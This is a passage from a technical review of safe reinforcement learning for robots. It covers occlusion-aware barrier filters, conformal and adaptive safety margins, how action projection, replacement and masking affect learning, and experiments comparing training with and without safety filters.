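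Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, treat the whole hidden area as a place where an obstacle might be. If the braking cart approaches a doorway it can't see into, someone could be standing at the very edge of the hidden area, about to walk out at 1.6 m/s. The cart therefore needs the same 1.31 m from that edge as from a visible person. As it gets closer or swings wide, it sees more of the doorway and the hidden area shrinks. The filter works as follows:

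1. Enclose each hidden area in a polygon with no inward corners.
2. Move every side of the polygon outwards by $\bar v s+r$ to cover the time $s$ from now, where $\bar v$ is the assumed top speed of a hidden obstacle and $r$ allows for the sizes of the robot and obstacle and for measurement error.
3. Simulate a backup manoeuvre and check that it stays outside the growing polygons and ends in a state from which the robot can stay safe.
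4. Turn these conditions into linear constraints for a projection filter's quadratic program.

Kim and colleagues do not consider stopping enough. In their simulations, the backup manoeuvre moved the robot away from the nearest hidden areas at up to 1 m/s, the assumed top speed of the hidden obstacles.

OcclusionCBF was tested in 100 random scenes at each of several obstacle densities. Each scene was a 30 m square in which moving obstacles blocked the robot's view of one another. At the highest densities, a wheeled robot completed its route in 86% of scenes with 30 obstacles, and an acceleration-controlled robot completed its route in 70% of scenes with 50. No other method with strict constraints did better at any density. Each update took 1.6 to 4.5 ms, compared with 7 to 187 ms for planners that also allowed for hidden obstacles. In a hardware test, a second robot came out from behind a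 wall. A filter that considered only visible obstacles reacted too late and the robots collided, while OcclusionCBF steered the robot away before the other came into view.

The proof covers every hidden motion within the assumed speed limit, yet the robot failed in 14% and 30% of the densest scenes. These results are consistent with the proof because it requires the robot to have a valid backup manoeuvre after every sensor update, and nothing ensures that the robot has one when moving obstacles can create a new hidden area at any moment. The proof also assumes that the filter checks the backup continuously, but the program checks it only at sampled times.

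### A margin from past errors

Worst-case sets prepare for things that people rarely do. Conformal prediction instead uses a record of how far off a predictor has been. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, collect $k$ recorded encounters that the predictor did not see in training. For each one they calculate the distance between the predicted and the actual position. They sort these errors from smallest to largest, and the margin $C$ is the error with rank

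$$p=\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of a larger error and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 encounters and $\delta=0.05$, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.2 m, the idealised cart has to stay 0.7 m from the predicted position to keep its half metre from the real one.

The rule works because the error in a new encounter of the same kind is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 old errors and one new one, the new error has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This requires no assumption about how people move or how good the predictor is, though a poor predictor produces a larger margin.

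A plan needs a margin for every future step. If the robot looks ten steps ahead and accepts a 5% chance that any of the ten margins fails, the simplest approach is to allow each step a 0.5% chance of failure. With 99 encounters, the margin would be the error at rank 100 × 0.995, rounded up to 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the rule sets the margin to infinity and the robot can't move. A finite margin requires at least 199 encounters, and with exactly 199 it is the largest error in the record. Recording one person for longer doesn't count as more encounters, because successive errors in predicting the same person's motion are related.

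Lindemann and colleagues used these margins in a planner that replans at every step. In a simulation with three pedestrians, they allowed a 5% failure rate over 20 steps. The pedestrians' actual paths stayed within the margins in 498 of 500 test runs, so splitting the failure probability between steps made the margins larger than necessary. Replanning at every step lowered the average cost from 414 to 367 compared with following the first plan to the end.

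In a second test, a simulated car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and came too close to them in one of 100 runs. The theory doesn't strictly cover this result, because the run lasted 60 steps and Lindemann and colleagues had too little data to split the failure probability more than 30 ways. They also used the smallest of several margins for each look-ahead time and let the planner break constraints for a penalty. When the plan had to cover the entire run, the planner found no solution, so statistical margins can also freeze a robot.

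The 95% is an average over everyone in the data. If one person in 20 runs and the rest walk, the margin could hold for every walker and fail for every runner.

### When people react to the robot

The ranking argument assumes that new encounters resemble the recorded ones. Lindemann and colleagues state this as the assumption that the robot's actions don't change how people move. They consider it roughly true of a car that drives conservatively, but people step back from a vehicle that accelerates towards them. A smaller margin changes how the robot behaves and therefore how people respond, which in turn changes the margin it needs. In reinforcement learning, the policy also keeps changing, so errors recorded under an earlier policy may be a poor guide to errors under the current one.

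*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that ignores this reaction. The margin was supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated only once settled at about 0.54 m and contained the path in almost no runs. Recalculating the margin from 1,000 new runs after each policy change also gave coverage near zero at first, because each margin was based on the previous policy. Coverage recovered once the policy had nearly stopped changing. Low coverage doesn't necessarily mean collisions, since a pedestrian who moves away from the car also leaves the predicted path.

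Their solution is to add an allowance for the policy change itself:

$$r_{\text{new}}=q+\beta\,\|\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\|$$

Here $q$ is the margin calculated from runs of the old policy, and $\beta$ limits how far a given change in the robot's actions can shift a person's path. The new policy depends on the new margin, so the equation has the unknown on both sides. If the right-hand term is at most $\kappa$ times the change in the margin, and $q$ is smaller than the present margin $r$, the smallest safe choice is

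$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose the present margin is 2 m, a margin of only 0.8 m would have been enough in the recent runs, and $\kappa$ is 0.25. The next margin is 1.04 m. The robot moves toward the smaller margin in stages, with new data at each stage. In the pedestrian test, this method reduced the margin to about 0.78 m while coverage stayed at or above 90%.

In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. All the methods avoided every collision, apparently because the other quadcopters reacted little to changes in the first one's policy. The new method still flew best, since its margin fell from 8 m to about 1 m, while the fixed margin was 1.31 m. The paper proves that the margin converges when $\kappa$ is below 1/3, but this test used 0.6, so the convergence here is only an experimental result.

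The method also needs a safe margin to start from and a valid value for $\beta$. Because a pedestrian's $\beta$ can't be observed directly, the method again requires a worst-case assumption about people, this time about how strongly they react.

### Margins that change during operation

An adaptive conformal margin needs no such limit, because it responds to its own errors. After each step, the robot checks whether the latest error was within the margin $\rho$ and applies

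$$\rho\leftarrow\rho+\gamma\,(0.95-z)$$

where $z$ is 1 if it was and 0 if not. With $\gamma=2$ cm, every success shrinks the margin by 0.1 cm and every miss enlarges it by 1.9 cm. The margin therefore stops drifting only when about one step in 20 is a miss. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses adaptive margins to build shields around moving agents while the robot operates.

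The guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to any single encounter. The margin grows only after a miss, and an hour's misses could all occur in the few seconds when a person behaves unusually.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tries to enlarge margins before conditions get worse. The method, LILAC+, forecasts traffic density, how aggressively others drive and how noisy the sensors are. It adjusts the margins in three ways:

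- It sets the required gaps, closing speeds and times to collision to suit the present and forecast conditions.
- It tightens these limits further if it expects conditions to change faster than the system has recently managed to adapt.
- It divides the remaining violation budget over the remaining steps and allows less per step when the forecast risk is high. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, for example, the limit is 0.1 per step in calm traffic and 0.05 if the risk term doubles the divisor.

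In a simulated motorway merge with strong changes in conditions, LILAC+ averaged 1.55 violations, compared with 4.76 for fixed constraints and 165.10 for a policy without constraints. It also had the lowest reward, at 109.70, compared with 119.48 for fixed constraints and 177.56 without constraints. LILAC+ kept less total clearance than the fixed constraints, so it didn't reduce violations just by always staying farther away.

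However, the program read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate them, and Tomashevskiy acknowledges that a wrong estimate or forecast could produce the wrong constraints. The test covers a single driving task and doesn't show whether a stricter set of fixed constraints would have done as well.

### Why calibrated margins fail in closed loop

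A policy change can also invalidate a margin when no people are around. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, studied margins for errors in a model of the robot's own motion. A Koopman model describes the robot with more quantities than its position and speed, chosen so that a linear equation roughly predicts how they change. This keeps the filter's optimisation problem a simple quadratic program. The margin, set at the 95th percentile of past prediction errors, tightens the barrier condition.

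Kushwaha and Biron first built the models the common way, by running a trained policy with a little random noise added to its actions. The margins covered about 95% of errors on new runs of that policy. On other trained policies, coverage fell to as low as 3% for simulated quadcopters and 0.2% for a simulated running robot.

The cause was too little variety in the data. When a policy nearly always takes the same action in a given state, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the state or the action caused what happened next. In one case, only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. The model for the three-dimensional quadcopter even had the wrong sign for one motor's effect on vertical speed. It predicted well as long as the robot behaved like the original policy, but reinforcement learning produces policies that behave differently.

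Increasing the noise during data collection from between 0.02 and 0.05 to 0.3 solved much of the problem. The table shows the median coverage on trained policies, against a target of 95%.

| Task | Little noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2D quadcopter, holding position | 72% | 96% |
| 2D quadcopter, following a path | 54% | 88% |
| 3D quadcopter, holding position | 80% | 96% |
| 3D quadcopter, following a path | 31% | 93% |
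| Two-legged walker | 23% | 64% |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 18% | 53% |

Recalculating the margin from a new policy's errors without improving the model also restored coverage. But the margins became 5 to 13 times as large, and the motors could no longer reliably satisfy the tightened altitude constraints.

Kushwaha and Biron used the adaptive update during training for the walker and the running robot, whose contacts with the ground are hard to model. The walker then exceeded its speed limit in 2.4% of steps, compared with 31.9% with a fixed margin. For the running robot, the figures were 0.0% and 72.3%.

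An earlier version of the paper included conformal safety theorems. Kushwaha and Biron withdrew them because changing the policy breaks the assumption behind the ranking. Splitting the failure probability over every step and constraint of a run would also have required more data than they had, so the margins would again have been infinite.

They now test the complete system instead. After training, they freeze the policy and try a series of margins, from eight times the calibrated size down to zero, each on a fresh set of runs. A margin passes if it produces no more than 8 unsafe runs in 300, which certifies with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs are unsafe. They stop at the first margin that fails and use the last one that passed. The certificate doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, because it is based on observed runs.

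Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 were certified, and none of the 68 was unsafe in more than 4% of a further 200 runs. For most quadcopter policies trained with the better-performing of two learning algorithms, even a zero margin passed, because they rarely came near the constraints. The walker spent 69% of its steps close to its speed limit. With the better-performing algorithm's trained margins, 80% of its runs included a violation. The certified margins reduced this to 0.1%, but the walker barely moved, so its reward fell from 2,546 to 318.

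A certificate applies only to the conditions of the test. When Kushwaha and Biron made the 3D quadcopter 5% heavier, it broke its altitude limit in every run, even when the filter used the simulator's own physical model. The certificate also stops applying once the policy changes, so it can't cover training.

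## What enforcement does to the policy being learned

When the gap is 0.55 m, projection changes proposed speeds of 0.8 and 1.0 m/s to 0.5 m/s, so the idealised cart earns the same reward for either proposal. A training algorithm improves a policy by comparing the results of different actions, and these identical results give it no basis for preferring one proposal to the other. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

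Suppose the cart carries an open cup and the best speed at this point is 0.2 m/s. A policy that explores by proposing speeds between 0.7 and 0.9 m/s gets the same result every time, so it can't learn that slower is better until it happens to propose a speed below 0.5 m/s.

Projection discards only the part of a proposal that points outside the safe action set. If the cart could also move sideways along a long wall, the algorithm could still learn which sideways speed works best. Replacing an unsafe proposal with a fixed backup discards the whole proposal and makes the outcome jump at the boundary. A proposal of 0.50 m/s moves the cart at 0.50 m/s, while a proposal of 0.51 m/s stops it. The linear mask avoids aliasing because it maps different outputs to different actions.

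### Filter in the environment or in the policy

A training algorithm can treat the filter as part of the environment. If the filter reduces a proposed speed of 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s, the algorithm treats 0.8 m/s as the policy's action and the result of moving at 0.5 m/s as the environment's response. Standard algorithms can do this without changes. Alternatively, the filter can be the last layer of the policy. The policy's action is then 0.5 m/s, and the algorithm calculates how changing the proposed speed would change the corrected speed.

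Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the correction is treated as part of the policy or as part of the environment. The chain from state to proposed action to corrected action to result is also the same either way.

For some algorithms, the learning is identical too. A2C, for example, trains a policy that draws its actions at random, and makes a draw more likely if the result was better than expected for that state. The expectation depends only on the state, so from the same starting point, every update is the same whether the action counts as 0.8 or 0.5 m/s.

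The two arrangements differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy always outputs the same action in a given state. TD3 trains a critic $q(s,a)$ to estimate the future reward of each action, then shifts the policy's output in the direction in which $q$ rises. With the filter in the environment, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\pi(s)\ \nabla_a q(s,a_{\text{prop}})\bigr]$$

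where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. With the filter in the policy, it follows

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\pi(s)\ \nabla_a\Phi(s,a_{\text{prop}})\ \nabla_a q(s,a^*)\bigr]$$

where $\Phi$ is the projection and $a^*$ the corrected action.

At 0.55 m, a perfect critic in the first formula gives every proposal above 0.5 m/s the same value, so its slope there is zero. In the second formula, the critic evaluates only the executed speed. It may correctly have a slope of −2 at 0.5 m/s, meaning a slower approach would be better. But the projection outputs 0.5 m/s for every proposal above that speed, so the projection's slope is zero, and so is the product of the two slopes.

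In practice, the projection's zero slope is worse than the critic's. Because a learned critic is imperfect, its slope above 0.5 m/s is rarely exactly zero and may still point the right way, whereas the projection's slope in the blocked direction is exactly zero in every update.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate how a safety filter affects learning with a simulated quadcopter in one fixed state, where the best action was safe. Without a filter, the policy reached that action after 50 updates. When the filter was part of the environment, the policy's proposed actions never entered the safe action set, and projecting them onto it would not have given the best action. When the filter was part of the policy, the proposed actions didn't improve in the direction the filter blocked.

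### Restoring the lost signal

The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for each correction, for example by $w\|a_{\text{prop}}-a^*\|^2$. With $w=1$, the penalty is 0.09 for a proposal of 0.8 m/s and 0.25 for one of 1.0 m/s, so the algorithm can distinguish them again. If the filter is part of the environment, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward.

That doesn't work when the filter is part of the policy, because the signal must still pass through a projection with zero slope. Earlier methods therefore add the distance directly to the policy's loss. This moves proposed actions to the edge of the safe set but no further, since the distance is zero everywhere inside it.

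Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that predicts the total of present and future penalties. At 0.55 m, a proposal of 0.5 m/s needs no correction, but it takes the cart to 0.5 m, where the filter must correct any further forward movement. The critic's prediction includes the penalty for that later correction, so it can push the proposal below 0.5 m/s.

The table gives the average return (total reward) of TD3 policies on four simulated tasks. Values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the return with the best of four penalty weights.

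| Task | In environment, no remedy | In environment, penalty | In policy, no remedy | In policy, distance term | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | -11.5 | -13.2 | -10.5 | -8.1 | -7.5 |
| Quadcopter | -49.4 | -42.8 | -66.3 | -49.3 | -44.3 |
| Navigation | -34.2 | -32.7 | -51.3 | -26.1 | -31.0 |
| Building energy | -16.1 | -18.7 | -26.5 | -13.6 | -12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy without a remedy was clearly worse on three tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. Adding a remedy made it match or beat the other arrangement, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long. The distance term did best in navigation, where an obstacle always lay between start and goal and the best action was usually at the edge of the safe action set. The comparison somewhat favours the remedies, because their best weight was picked afterwards and the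 plain versions had no weight to choose.

A penalty can also make the policy avoid corrections too strongly. In the energy task, the penalty reduced the filter's interventions from about 17 to 3 per episode, but the return fell.

### Which action to record

Training algorithms learn from records of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. After a correction there are two actions to choose from, and Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording the step. Suppose the cart earns 1 point per centimetre of progress and loses 2 points for a correction. Its proposal of 0.8 m/s at 0.55 m then gives these records:

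| What the algorithm records | Action | Next gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.8 m/s | 0.50 m | 5 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 0.8 m/s | 0.50 m | 3 |
| Executed action | 0.5 m/s | 0.50 m | 5 |
| Both | 0.8 m/s and 0.5 m/s | 0.50 m | 3 and 5 |

The choice of which action to record is critical for on-policy algorithms, which assume that the current policy chose every recorded action. Suppose the policy draws its speed from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. More than 99% of its proposals exceed the 0.5 m/s limit, so the cart nearly always moves at exactly 0.5 m/s. If the algorithm records 0.5 m/s, it treats an action three standard deviations below the mean as the policy's usual choice.

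The error affects every update. The algorithm shifts the mean $\mu$ in proportion to $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which is −30 for a recorded speed of 0.5 m/s. If the result was better than expected, the mean moves sharply towards 0.5 m/s. If it was worse, the mean moves up, further into the unsafe range. When the algorithm records the proposals instead, the shifts from proposals above and below 0.8 m/s cancel out on average, as they should, because the choice between those proposals made no difference.

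Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) state in *Safety Filtering While Training* that on-policy training must store the proposed action. Markgraf and colleagues' update for stochastic policies also uses the proposed action, even when the filter is part of the policy, because it combines the value of the executed action with the probability of the proposed one.

Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, so they can record either the proposed action or the executed one. Recording only the executed action treats the filter as an expert to imitate. The critic then learns the value of the executed 0.5 m/s but gets no data on the proposed 0.8 m/s, whose value it may overestimate. Recording both, with a penalty on the proposed action, gives the critic data on each.

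With a mask on a list of actions, the policy's choice is always the executed action, so there is only one action to record. With a continuous mask, the algorithm should record the policy's output. Krasowski and colleagues warn that recording the transformed action instead makes learning inconsistent, because the mask changes every action whenever it narrows the range. For example, an output of 0.8 becomes 0.35 m/s when the gap to the obstacle is 0.55 m, but 0.8 m/s when the obstacle is far away.

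### Training with the filter switched on

A designer who trains a policy in a simulator can wait until after training to add the filter, but the policy then has to work with a filter it was not trained with.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect of enforcement on a simulated quadcopter following a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have violated the constraints. Their predictive filter corrected the actions during training, and larger corrections reduced the reward more. Every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The highest possible return was 250.

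| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Adding a filter to the policy that had trained without one lowered its return by about 10%. The policy kept heading out of the permitted area and the filter kept stopping it, so its motor commands changed more than twice as abruptly as those of the policy trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1. Filtering during training nearly eliminated violations, and the few that remained occurred because the filter could relax its constraints for a penalty. Filtering also made each training step about five times slower, but the filtered policies needed 2.5 times fewer steps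 to pass a return of 200.

Training with the filter improved final performance only slightly over a well-chosen violation penalty, at 214.1 against 210.3, with standard deviations of about 14. The gain over the penalty was also small on a real quadcopter, where the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1 out of 375, compared with 311.7 for a policy trained with a violation penalty and 263.5 for one trained with neither.

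### When a filter costs no final performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter does not reduce the reward the finished policy earns, even though it takes options away. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with some safe action, where "safe" refers to the largest possible safe set.

The highest reward achievable with the filter equals that of the best safe policy. A policy that always stays in the safe set proposes only safe actions, so it earns the same reward with or without the filter. Filtered behaviour is safe whatever the policy proposes, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy. If training with the filter comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest achievable reward, the policy and filter together therefore come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy. This holds whichever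 safe action the filter substitutes, so replacement can do as well as projection.

The proof assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, and the environment and filter don't change over time. A safety margin that adapts during training violates the last assumption. The proof also doesn't cover overcautious filters. At a gap of 0.55 m, a barrier function with $\alpha=1$ per second limits the cart to 0.05 m/s, although 0.5 m/s would be safe. If the reward penalizes time, the cart loses reward by moving this slowly.

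The theorem also does not guarantee that a given algorithm will find the best policy. If an algorithm already has a convergence guarantee, the theorem extends it to the filtered environment, but practical algorithms for continuous actions rarely have one. The failed training runs in Markgraf and colleagues' experiments are therefore consistent with the theorem.

The paper tests the theory on a simulated car in two navigation tasks, with five training runs for each. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car would reach a known safe state such as a standstill. It allowed no violations, and the final return was at least as high as with an unfiltered policy or Constrained Policy Optimization. In the task that rewarded fast laps near a wall, the policy also learned much faster with the filter, probably because the filter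 prevented so many crashes. The filter made less difference in the other task, where the shortest route was often safe anyway.

These results hold only if the same filter runs at deployment. *FAITH* keeps its filter at deployment. Its reward has no safety term, and the policy learns to adapt to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* calls keeping the same filter critical, because the policy learns to cooperate with it and avoid unnecessary overrides.

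### Taking the filter away

Some designers want to remove the filter after training because it takes computing time and can react to dangers that aren't there when sensors are noisy. But *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the safety guarantee applies to the filtered action, so the policy alone isn't covered.

Aliasing makes removing the filter especially risky. With the filter on, a cart policy that proposes 1.0 m/s at 0.55 m does as well as one that proposes 0.5 m/s, so training doesn't favor the safe proposal. Without the filter, the first policy drives the cart to 0.45 m. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports that in its hardest setting, with three agents and four obstacles, policies trained with a standard algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed.

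That paper adds a training term that makes the policy imitate a filtered reference controller. This eliminated collisions in the training setting, but when there were more agents (16) than in training, collisions occurred in 2 to 13% of episodes. Giving the task reward more weight relative to imitation helped more agents reach their goals but increased these collisions.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine a filter during training with a reward term that teaches the policy to do without it:

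$$r_{\text{safe}}=\min\bigl(0,\ \dot h+\alpha h\bigr)+\exp\left(-\frac{\|a_{\text{prop}}-a^*\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1$$

The first part penalises a proposal for breaking the barrier condition, and the rest penalises its distance from the corrected action. For the cart at 0.55 m, with $\alpha=10$ per second and $\sigma=0.5$ m/s, the penalty is zero for a proposal of 0.5 m/s, 0.60 for 0.8 m/s and 1.13 for 1.0 m/s. The cart still executes 0.5 m/s each time, but the algorithm can now distinguish the proposals.

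Yang and colleagues tested the policies in 1,000 random two-dimensional scenes with obstacles. The table shows the share of scenes in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

With the filter removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than one with no safety training. Training with the reward term alone worked almost as well as combining the two, so the reward term accounts for nearly all of the performance that remains without the filter. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up convergence. Training with the filter helped somewhat more when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, with success rates of 91.7% for the combination and 87.6% for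 the reward term alone. Even the best policy failed in 7.3% of scenes without the filter, compared with 1.0% with it.

The method also worked on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Without a filter, the robot avoided obstacles even when its speed command would have led to a collision, and climbed stairs 0.3 m high that a policy trained without the method couldn't climb. One advantage of removing the filter is that the robot doesn't need the information the barrier function uses. For the stairs, the barrier function used the position of the next step, which was available in the simulator. The real robot had no sensor for the stairs and climbed them using only its sense of its own movement, so it couldn't have run a filter with that barrier function.

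In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) also leave the filter out of training. They train simulated vehicles at a junction, where each vehicle's safe actions depend on what the others do and filtering all of them together takes a lot of computation. The reward falls in proportion to how far the vehicles' combined actions violate the barrier conditions, up to a limit. Training with this penalty earned more reward than using penalties based on distance or time to collision, and was less sensitive to the penalty's settings.

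### Using the filter only as a teacher

A policy trained behind a filter never encounters the results of its own mistakes. The cart never reaches 0.47 m, so the policy cannot learn what to do there. If someone later removes the filter, the policy may enter states it did not encounter in training. Park and colleagues designed DODGER to avoid this problem. During training, the robot executes whatever the policy proposes, and the filter only calculates what it would have done instead.

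DODGER trains a simulated humanoid to walk to a goal among moving obstacles. Each training step works as follows:

1. Ten times a second, the policy chooses a forward acceleration, a sideways acceleration and a turning rate. A walking controller, trained beforehand, turns these into leg movements.
2. A quadratic program finds the nearest action that satisfies the barrier conditions for up to ten obstacles. It needed slack in only 0.4% of cases.
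3. The robot executes the policy's original action, safe or not.
4. The reward falls by up to 100 points, depending on how far the proposal was from the filter's answer.
5. If the proposal broke a barrier condition or a speed limit, the algorithm also reduces future reward by up to 25%, using the method from *CaT*.

Park and colleagues had to modify the last step because the method in *CaT* assumes that rewards are never negative. DODGER subtracts 55 points for a collision, and a 25% reduction would have shrunk that penalty to about 41 points. They use two value estimates, one for gains and one for penalties, and reduce only the gains.

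The experiments compared DODGER with two versions of CBF-RL, both of which executed the filtered actions during training. One summed the barrier penalties for all obstacles, and the other, CBF-RL-Min, counted only the most critical obstacle. Training ended in scenes with 20 obstacles moving at up to 0.6 m/s, and a policy counted as converged once it averaged at least 95% success over three evaluations. DODGER converged after about 114 million steps and CBF-RL-Min after 277 million. The version that summed the penalties had reached only 72.3% success after 600 million steps.

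With obstacles moving at up to 0.8 m/s, DODGER converged after 536 million steps, while neither baseline converged within 1,200 million. CBF-RL-Min reached 88.5% success, and the other version reached 0.4%.

Executing the policy's own actions may not have caused the improvement, because DODGER also reduces future reward after violations and has two value estimates, whereas the baselines use a different barrier penalty. The large gap between the two baselines shows how much the penalty's design matters by itself. A baseline identical to DODGER except for executing the filtered actions would have isolated the effect.

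A smaller experiment gives more direct support. Park and colleagues trained DODGER and CBF-RL on a simulated car that drove at 1 m/s near a round obstacle, a problem simple enough for them to compute the unsafe states by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They compared these with the states that each method's value estimate marked as risky. DODGER's estimate covered 94.7% of the unsafe region, and CBF-RL's covered 71.2%. Both also marked some safe states as risky, over an area equal to 8.9% of the unsafe region for DODGER and 18.5% for CBF-RL.

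The choice of barrier function matters even when the function only guides training. Park and colleagues compared versions of DODGER trained with the dynamic parabolic barrier, a collision cone, a distance barrier, or the distance barrier with an extra penalty on turning. In the table, "near the limit" means a turning rate of at least 0.9 rad/s, where the maximum command was 1 rad/s.

| Barrier used in training | Training steps to converge | Turn commands near the limit | Actual turning near the limit |
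|---|---|---|---|
| Parabolic | 114 million | 5% | 1% |
| Distance | 166 million | 87% | 19% |
| Distance, turning penalised | 154 million | 62% | 15% |
| Collision cone | Not within 600 million | – | – |

The robot learned to avoid obstacles with the distance barrier, but it also learned to turn almost constantly. With the collision cone barrier, it rarely collided but reached its goal in only 23% of episodes and ran out of time in 76%. These timeouts are to be expected, because the barrier treats even a slow, distant approach as unsafe.

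Because the filter never intervenes during training, the policy can commit violations in simulation. This makes the method unsuitable for a robot learning on real hardware near people. DODGER also has no runtime filter at deployment, so nothing checks the policy's actions there. Park and colleagues didn't report how the trained policy would perform with a filter added.

They did test it without one on a real Unitree G1, which walked to a goal among five moving pedestrians. The barrier value fell below zero three times, but the robot touched no one and reached its goal. Two of the three drops were apparently caused by perception errors. The robot's laser scanner initially registered two people standing close together as one object. When the estimated size of an object changed, the tracking software treated the change as movement towards the robot. The third time, a pedestrian was walking at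 an estimated 0.9 m/s, faster than any obstacle in training.

The barrier value can turn negative well before contact, and the estimated outlines of the robot and the pedestrians never overlapped. A runtime filter using the same measurements would have reacted to the two false alarms, but also to the fast pedestrian, whom the policy had to handle without a filter.

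## How the methods compare on static and dynamic robot tasks

Few experiments test several enforcement methods with the same safety check. Krasowski and colleagues ran the first such comparison of replacement, projection and masking, on two simulated balancing tasks with fixed constraints. A pendulum had to stay upright, and a quadcopter that could move only in a vertical plane had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. Neither task had obstacles, but each machine had to stay inside a precomputed safe set of positions, angles and speeds. All three methods used the same set, so none had the benefit of a better model.

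Policies were trained with five algorithms, ten times each. TD3 and SAC output continuous actions and learn from stored records of past actions. DQN, a form of Q-learning, chooses from a list of actions. PPO, an on-policy algorithm, ran in two versions, one with continuous actions and one with a list. The replacement method substituted a random safe action for an unsafe one.

No safeguarded policy violated a constraint. On the quadcopter task without a safeguard, TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94 to 96% after training. Discrete PPO had no violations after training without a safeguard, and it earned more reward than it did with any of the three safeguards.

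The table gives the average reward on the quadcopter task after training, without any penalty for interventions. Values closer to zero are better, and the brackets show the intervention rate.

| Training algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | -0.39 (23%) | -0.31 (47%) | -0.43 |
| PPO, list of actions | -0.13 (2%) | -0.34 (46%) | -0.25 |
| TD3 | -0.19 (12%) | -0.25 (26%) | -0.16 |
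| DQN | -0.05 (0%) | -0.09 (12%) | -0.15 |

Replacement did best on average, but projection beat it with continuous PPO, and masking beat it with TD3. With SAC, replacement scored -0.15 and projection -0.20. Some of the gaps between methods are small compared with the standard deviations, which were as high as 0.16.

The choice of backup action mattered about as much as the choice of method. Replacing the random safe action with a failsafe controller raised the reward from -0.39 to -0.27 with continuous PPO, but lowered it from -0.13 to -0.34 with the list version of PPO and from -0.19 to -0.26 with TD3.

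The pendulum hardly separated the methods. Nearly every combination scored between -0.06 and -0.15, so the case for replacement rests on the quadcopter.

### Why replacement did well

Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection tends to leave the robot with few safe actions in the next step, because it moves unsafe proposals only as far as the edge of the safe action set. For the idealised cart at a gap of 0.55 m, projection reduces a proposed approach speed of 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s. One step later the gap is 0.5 m, where every approach speed is unsafe. A random safe action instead widens the gap to 0.575 m on average, and from there the cart can safely approach at up to 0.75 m/s.

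Taking a random action that moves the robot away from the edge of its safe set probably helps more in balancing tasks than elsewhere. A quadcopter that has to hover in the middle of the set loses little from such an action, but a cart that has to reach a shelf at the edge loses progress each time.

Small numerical errors also left projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so the method needed a fallback. Based on these tests, Krasowski and colleagues would recommend projection only to designers who already have a barrier function or a predictive filter.

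Masking was also at a disadvantage because its linear map for continuous actions excluded many safe actions. Stolz and colleagues later used masks that fit the safe set more closely, and these matched or beat random replacement. In 2025, Jin and colleagues still cited the original benchmark as evidence that replacement performs best, but the benchmark's results don't support a single ranking for all tasks.

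Other comparisons in Krasowski and colleagues' survey also had mixed results. Ceusters and colleagues found that a failsafe controller worked better than random replacement for managing an energy system. In Brosowsky and colleagues' tests of adaptive cruise control, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. Wang found that driving agents reached the goal less often with a masked list of actions than with continuous projection, but the list had only three actions, which may explain the difference.

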